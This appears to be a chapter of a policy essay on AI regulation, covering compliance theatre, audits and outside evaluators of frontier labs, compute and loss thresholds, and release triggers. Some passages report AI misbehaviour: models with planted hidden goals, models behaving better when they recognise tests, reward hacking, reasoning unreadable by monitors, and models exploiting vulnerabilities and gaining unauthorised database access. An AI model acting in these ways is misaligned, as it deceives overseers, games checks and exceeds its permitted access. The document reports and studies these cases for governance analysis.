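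Finding out what a rule would have been without the industry's influence is usually the hardest part, but earlier drafts can help. New York's legislature first passed a broader law, then rewrote it to match California's after Governor Hochul objected. A researcher could find out which companies had asked her for changes and compare what the two versions required of those companies. If companies obtained the rewrite and it left the public less safe, it would be a case of corrosive capture. To find an entry barrier, the researcher would have to look for a change that made the law harder on newcomers.

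## Compliance theatre

Even a rule that no company helped to write can lead to compliance theatre, where companies change their paperwork without reducing the risk. Suppose a law requires a person to review every loan refusal that a bank's AI system recommends. The bank hires a reviewer, who approves a refusal every four seconds. The bank would pass an inspection that checks only whether it has a reviewer.

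### Two gaps between a rule and its goal

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell describe two ways a policy can fail to achieve its goal. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, as if the bank had a review policy but no reviewer. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, sometimes at great expense, but this does little for the goal, as with the reviewer who has four seconds per case.

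Only means–ends decoupling is strong but misdirected governance. If the bank has no reviewer, the regulator lacks the capacity to enforce its rule, and more inspectors would help. They would not help if the bank has a reviewer who is hurried, because they would only confirm that the reviewer exists.

Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is becoming more common because outsiders increasingly demand audits and evaluations, which make it harder to ignore a policy altogether. If they are right, tougher enforcement could lead organisations that had ignored a rule to follow it without achieving its purpose. For example, a bank fined for having no reviewer may well hire the cheapest one the rule allows.

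Older research suggests how this happens. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself, and that organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that US employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination without defining compliance, by setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges came to accept these as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the employers had in effect helped define the law they were obeying.

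AI audits could develop in the same way. Sözen Esen (2026) argues in *The Translation Layer* that audits define what compliance looks like in a technical setting as well as recording it. She thinks regulators and programmers need this translation, but warns that without expert judgement it can become a checklist exercise.

### How the EU will assess a high-risk system

In the EU, a high-risk AI system will have to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The EU has postponed this requirement, so there is no record yet of how well the assessments work.

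Under Article 43 of the AI Act, only some high-risk systems need approval from an independent body, though people often assume that all of them do.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied officially recognised technical standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state |
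| The other seven sensitive areas: infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections | The provider |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |

Consider a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Employment is one of the seven areas, so the company assesses its own product.

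| Step | What the company does | Does this step test the software's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Lists foreseeable harms, chooses safeguards and tests the software against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Describes the design, training data and test results | No |
| Quality system | Writes down procedures and who is responsible for what | No |
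| Internal control | Verifies its quality system, examines its documentation, and checks that the development process and monitoring plan match it | No |
| Declaration and CE mark | Signs a declaration that the software complies, and adds the mark that allows sale across the EU | No |
| Monitoring after sale | Collects data on how the software performs in use | Yes |

The company runs both steps that test behaviour, and it picks the metrics and thresholds itself. Suppose it tests the software on applications for office jobs, but its customers mainly use it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, many of whom write in a second language. The company could complete every step honestly and still not know that the software ranks these applicants too low.

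Using a notified body would only partly solve the problem, because it too works mostly from the quality system and the documentation. But it must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, and a company assessing itself is unlikely to find its own tests unsatisfactory.

Self-assessment need not be theatre. The company knows its software better than any outsider, and by signing the declaration it takes legal responsibility for compliance. National authorities can demand the documentation and training data later. If the documents don't settle whether the software discriminates, a body that protects fundamental rights can ask for a technical test. The procedure therefore depends on authorities being willing to examine the software once it is on the market.

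The employers that buy the software have duties of their own, including human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations and reports that teams asked to prove human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. Sharma wants a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a defined trigger for intervening and a record of what happened.

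This evidence would expose an employer with no oversight at all. To catch the four-second reviewer, an inspector would also need to know how long each review took and how often the reviewer overruled the software.

### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, shows how hard it can be to tell the two gaps apart. It requires a yearly bias audit centred on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

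The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies by publishing it. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but doesn't have to cover age or disability. An employer that hasn't used the tool before can rely on an audit of other employers' data, so the results may not hold for its own applicants.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and transparency notices from 13.

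It is unclear how many of the other 95% broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer without a report might be ignoring the law, using a tool that it considers exempt or using no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that good, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

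A later audit by the state comptroller helps explain why the city had found so few violations. The city department relied on complaints and received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, about three-quarters of their calls were misrouted.

The evidence mainly shows policy–practice decoupling. It doesn't show theatre, because too few employers have complied for anyone to see whether compliance helps. But the law's design gives some reason to expect theatre if the city starts enforcing it strictly, because every employer could publish a ratio, good or bad, and go on hiring as before. The best argument against this prediction is that rejected applicants could use a bad ratio in a discrimination suit, which employers would presumably rather avoid.

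### Audits that go out of date

Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that an EU conformity assessment of generative AI can be accurate when it is done but misleading a month later. They describe a chatbot that looks up documents before answering questions about creditworthiness. Three weeks after its assessment, the operator rebuilds the document index, and the share of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. By their reading, the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to reassess the chatbot, because the underlying model hasn't changed.

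The figures of 4% and 9% are illustrative, but Paul and Nandy measured a similar increase in a real advisory chatbot. Three index rebuilds over six weeks raised its error rate on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%, or from 16 wrong answers to about 35. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one chatbot and is weak evidence of how much other systems drift.

Their legal claim is less secure. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An index rebuild that doubled the error rate could meet this definition even though the model stayed the same. But weekly rebuilds probably wouldn't count if the provider had listed them in its original assessment. The Act also requires monitoring after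 sale, so a provider that never checked the system again would violate it.

Paul and Nandy propose 43 automatic checks that run whenever the operator updates the system. On the chatbot, the checks found the same eight problems as a team of experts working by hand, in 18 hours rather than 72. The experts also found the outdated assessment, but a periodic audit can't find such a problem between visits.

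Marino and Lane (2026) go further in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, arguing that only algorithms can keep up, because a system is likely to have changed by the time human assessors finish. They propose one program that inspects an AI system and another that repairs it, running in a loop until the inspection finds no violations.

Automating the checks would solve the timing problem but wouldn't ensure that they test for the right thing. Paul and Nandy also examined a system that writes marketing copy. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful text but let through 34% of claims designed to be technically true but deceptive. The system would have passed a continuous check for overt harm every day. Paul and Nandy warn that passing their checks certifies only what the checks cover.

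### Outside evaluators at frontier developers

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois leave developers a lot of room for compliance theatre. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and a vague one is easy to follow. An honest auditor could confirm that a developer had fully complied with its framework even if the framework required very little. It therefore matters a lot whether outsiders examine the developers' reasoning as well as their documents.

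The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, the company's assessments of the dangers of its own models. METR (2026) reviewed the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no".

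The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

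The public sentence was consistent with the estimated speed-up of 1.97, which is less than two. It would therefore be hard to catch with a ban on false statements, and enforcing a ban on misleading ones would require someone to know what the company had left out. METR could compare the public and private versions because Anthropic had shared the private one. Anthropic also believed that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which makes a deliberate attempt to mislead less likely.

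METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

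Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but readers have to take much of its judgement on trust.

The terms evaluators work under have varied considerably within a few months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older, stricter terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced employee-like access for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these.

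| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose this |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |
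| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment tests | Transluce reports to the company and the public |

Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the employee-like arrangement also allows METR to say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. That should make it harder for the company to hide embarrassing findings by claiming commercial secrecy.

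OpenAI's scheme has been less well received. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the scheme fell far short of what the company had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the scheme doesn't meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

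The access matters because dangers can arise well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses what the model does inside the company during development. According to Apollo, final tests could not have caught the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. A developer could therefore commission a flawless test of every model it releases and still miss such incidents.

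### Telling a check from a ritual

A useful check is one that a dangerous system would probably fail. Suppose one in five AI systems is dangerous, and an audit passes 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the dangerous ones. About 19% of certified systems are then dangerous, hardly better than the 20% among all systems. If the audit passed only 20% of the dangerous systems, the figure would fall to 5%, but the certificate could look exactly the same.

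Regulators need to check the auditors to find out which kind of audit they have. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that did this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The experiment instead assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and occasionally had someone else repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

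The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. Still, it suggests a weakness in the Illinois law, which bars audit fees that depend on the findings but lets the developer hire the auditor. A state could instead assign auditors, if it could find enough qualified ones.

A model's hidden goals are hard to measure, but researchers can plant one and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The experiment was small, but it supports the evaluators who say that access matters.

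Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that AI safety is ready for ordinary audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

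By this standard, METR's work at Anthropic is real checking with a serious limitation. METR has publicly disagreed with its host, which evaluators who check only for show rarely do. But the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the evidence for themselves. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this drawback but defended the redactions because the details could help rival laboratories go faster. Both concerns seem legitimate. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see the full evidence without publishing it, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

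### In defence of paperwork

People can use a document later for purposes its author didn't intend, though critics of compliance theatre sometimes write as if documents were worthless. For example, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractors' conversations for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these periodic reports but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose.

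Documents also create liability. If a developer publishes a framework and breaks it, a prosecutor has the broken promise in writing. But lawyers will try to make the promises vague, so a rule that relies on liability should specify some of what the framework must contain.

Finally, paperwork requirements can create some support for safety inside the company. A firm may hire a compliance officer only to satisfy a regulator, but the officer then has a salary, access to meetings and a professional reason to care about the rule.

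Evidence from US workplaces suggests that some diversity measures change outcomes much more than others. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 private workplaces over three decades. The share of women and Black people in management rose most after employers made particular staff or committees responsible for diversity. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had much less effect. Employers chose these measures themselves, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, and the pattern may not hold for AI safety.

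If the pattern carries over, a rule that gives someone the time and authority to object should do more than one that only requires a form. For example, a rule could limit the bank's reviewer to 20 cases an hour and give them the power to approve loans. The bank would then need 45 reviewers instead of one, which would give it a reason to prefer compliance theatre.

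## Rules tied to measures that stop tracking danger

The limit of 20 loan reviews an hour uses time as a proxy for care. It works as long as reviewers can read an application in three minutes. If the bank later asks applicants for ten years of account statements, its reviewers can keep to the limit and still approve refusals without having read the applications.

A regulatory proxy is a measurable quantity, like minutes per case, that a rule uses to stand for danger. Regulators need proxies because they can seldom measure danger directly, especially before anyone has been harmed. Any proxy will miss some dangerous cases and catch some harmless ones, and moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the proxy stops tracking danger, both kinds can increase even if the threshold stays the same and everyone obeys the rule.

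### Training compute as a first filter

The main proxy in frontier AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetical operations that computers perform to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so this model's developer would have extra duties in Europe. The model would be well below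 the 10²⁶ threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best available first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. A developer that cut its compute to avoid the rules would normally get a weaker model. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that such runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that regulators can use known statistical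 relationships between compute and performance to roughly predict what a run will produce.

Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and wanted regulators to choose safeguards mainly on the basis of tests. The AI model Grok 4 shows how loosely compute and capability can be related. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

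One of their assumptions is now out of date. They recommended counting only pretraining, the first stage and, at the time, by far the largest, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%. Developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. California counts this stage as well as fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

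### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. According to the research group Epoch AI, researchers estimate the rate of improvement by measuring the growth in capability and crediting better software with whatever part the growth in compute doesn't explain. The estimates vary a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, while Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months.

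At a sixfold saving per year, a tenfold saving takes ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match performance that once required 10²⁶.

| Time since the threshold was right | Sixfold gain a year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

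California's law dates from September 2025. At the faster rate, a developer could by early December 2026 use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to match the performance that took 10²⁶ when the law was made. At the slower rate, that reduction would take more than four years, and an occasional amendment would be enough to keep the threshold up to date.

Recent evidence favours the faster rate, or something near it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post.

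The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, but Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. Outsiders can only guess, and Anthropic says that they usually guess too high. Any public count of models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ therefore deserves some suspicion unless the developers supplied the numbers.

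Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that an Anthropic-drafted bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He also said that 10²⁵ is about one-hundredth of the level associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

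Kaplan's disclosure makes that comparison look weaker, because most of the 2026 Claude models exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to the future. Computing gets cheaper, so each year more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and many of them will use it to build something harmless.

### Duties on models and duties on developers

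How much an outdated threshold misses depends on whether the duties cover a whole company or only individual models. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a company has trained an old model with 2 × 10²⁶ and a newer, more capable one with 6 × 10²⁵. The law reaches both models if the old one makes the company subject to duties that cover everything it builds, but only the old one if the duties apply just to models above the threshold.

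California's law mixes the two approaches. The company becomes a "frontier developer" because of its old model, and whether it has the heavier duties depends on its revenue. But the duties mostly concern "frontier models", which the statute quoted by the California Department of Technology defines as those above 10²⁶ operations. The safety framework covers these models, as do the summaries of risks from internal use that CalMatters describes.

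| Law | What the main frontier duties apply to | Does the law reach the newer model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each general-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes, since it is above 10²⁵ |
| California SB 53 | Each model above 10²⁶, with heavier duties for large developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, since both follow California's definitions | Probably not |

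If Nesov is right about Anthropic's largest models, the company remains a frontier developer, but California doesn't require it to publish transparency reports for many of its other models. If he is wrong, and none of the company's models has ever passed 10²⁶, the law may not cover Anthropic at all. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models anyway, which is reassuring, but the law exists partly for developers that would rather publish nothing.

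The EU's version is more robust because its threshold is ten times lower and the European Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

### Computation after training

A training threshold also does not count the computation used to run the model (inference). Since late 2024, developers have offered reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Each step uses more computation, and more steps often produce better answers. A user can therefore use more computation at inference to get some of the ability that would otherwise have required more training.

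Ruiloba Portilla (2026) measured this trade-off in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at MIRI. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs fewer operations per token.

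A company that answers millions of questions a day would rather train a larger model once than pay 14 times as much for every answer, but a criminal who needs only one working cyberattack might accept that price. Training thresholds are therefore probably least reliable for rare uses with very high stakes, which are the uses that catastrophic-risk laws are meant to cover.

This substitution has limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and eventually stop helping, and that models with more training scored higher at every token budget. The gains also varied between tasks. OpenAI released two models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one on a test of scientific programming, but less on another test. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds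 remain useful, provided regulators allow for how much inference can improve a model's abilities.

Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about a less direct route, in which a developer can have a model reason at length, collect its best answers and train the next model on them. Nobody outside the companies can observe how far this has gone, but the cost of running one standard set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, so high-quality answers are becoming cheap to produce. Whether a threshold counts the computation used to produce them depends on its wording. The EU Act's preamble includes the generation of synthetic data in the total. Orrick's summary of California's law lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which may or may not cover generating synthetic data.

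### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction therefore means a lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

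Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On OpenAI's evaluation data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

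Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements from more efficient pretraining, which can make a model better while the compute figure falls or stays the same. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an early warning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric for limits.

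Kaplan replied to Pachocki in a December post. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table gives the loss figures that 凤凰网 took from the two companies' charts, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

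| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because they depend on the test data and on how each company splits text into tokens. But within each company, models with almost the same loss differ a great deal in ability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

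Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A developer could make a model's loss look worse by changing how training winds down or by giving the model a slightly different objective. Neither change would weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. Making a model look worse on capability tests is harder, because the developer would have to weaken the product or lie.

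Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. To support the claim that smaller models are riskier, Kaplan gives misalignment scores for four recent Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan concedes that the largest was also the best at noticing when it was being tested. It may have behaved better only because it recognized the tests.

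OpenAI fears the opposite effect, that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning that they don't write down and monitors can't read. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has enough data to show which stage of training is riskier.

Kaplan's figures are good evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. So the two scientists mostly disagree about how heavily loss should count in a combined measure.

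Capability tests also have problems as a replacement. They come after the developer has built the model, and good tests are becoming harder to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If every new model passes a test, regulators can't use it to identify the dangerous ones.

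### Public release as a trigger

Many AI rules begin to apply when a company releases a model, on the assumption that the model can do little harm before then. Release is therefore a second proxy for danger, though the rules don't describe it as one. The invented country's statute relied on the same proxy, since it covered only products on sale.

Events in 2026 have made that a poor assumption. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that AI models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Some of the year's incidents, including the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, happened while companies were still developing or testing the models.

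A company's most capable model may be unavailable to the public. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic was already using the November model internally.

The laws differ in how much they depend on a model's release. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though a developer must notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations. California ties its transparency reports to released models, according to an Assembly analysis of the bill, but developers must summarise risks from internal use whether or not they release the model.

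This second duty improves on a rule that applies only at release, but it covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, so an efficient in-house model could fall outside both the compute threshold and the release trigger. The summaries are also due only every three months by default. Between Anthropic's August and November models, the capability score rose from 175.8 to 186.3, so a summary could reach the state after the company had moved on to its next model, or the one after that.

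A better trigger might be a company's first internal use of a new model. Kaplan supports a version in which a developer would wait some days after training a model before using it for AI research, to leave time for safety tests. The wait wouldn't help with incidents during training, so the developer would also need tests and containment from the start.

### Updating and combining the measures

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that legislators are free to revise them. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, however, and whether legislatures act on such advice in time is part of the broader question of how easily laws can be changed.

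If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a threshold that was right in January would be six times too high by the following January, so even a prompt yearly revision would leave a gap. A legislature could allow for this by starting with a lower threshold. If the right threshold today were 10²⁶, a threshold of 1.7 × 10²⁵ would still cover every equally capable model a year later. For most of the year, though, it would also cover models too weak to worry about.

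The reviewers may also face pressure to move the threshold in the wrong direction. Orrick explains the yearly review as a response to scope creep, the prospect that cheaper computing will bring more developers under the law. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but better efficiency calls for lowering it. Heim and Koessler foresaw both reasons, and would also raise the threshold if tests showed that models just above it posed little risk or if society became better at withstanding attacks.

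One proposal is to combine compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. The available measures have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use several.

| Measure | When a regulator can first have it | Main blind spot | Cost of manipulating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | More efficient training; computation at the time of use | High, since less compute usually means a weaker model |
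| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | Low |
| Capability tests | After most or all of the training | Abilities that the tests don't cover | High, unless the developer or the model can hide abilities |
| Number of users | After release | Dangerous models that few people use | High, since it means turning customers away |

A layered rule could use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models face heavier duties. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would have to notify the regulator and submit the model to a standard set of tests. If the tests showed that the model was no help with weapons or cyberattacks, the start-up would have no further duties until it trained its next model.

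This would answer much of Sacks's objection, because a low threshold does little damage if it triggers only a form and some tests. It would also cover the efficient models that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses, but not a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. The regulator would therefore need the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can, and staff who could recognise which ones to designate.

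## Precautionary freezes and the cost of delay

Regulators who can't tell which AI systems are dangerous sometimes stop people from using any of them. Such a ban or pause is a precautionary freeze if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harm it prevents.

Suppose a health ministry bans software that examines retinal scans for diabetic eye disease. The software would save the sight of 200 people a year by catching the disease early, but it would wrongly reassure 20 others, who would go blind as a result. The ban is a freeze because it harms more people than it protects. If the numbers were reversed, the ban would be justified, however much money the manufacturer lost.

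Calling a rule a "freeze" is therefore a judgment about it, and anyone who makes that judgment needs some estimate of both numbers. The fairest way to judge officials is by the estimates they could have made at the time. A hold that turns out to have been unnecessary may still have been sensible, just as fire insurance is sensible for a house that never burns down.

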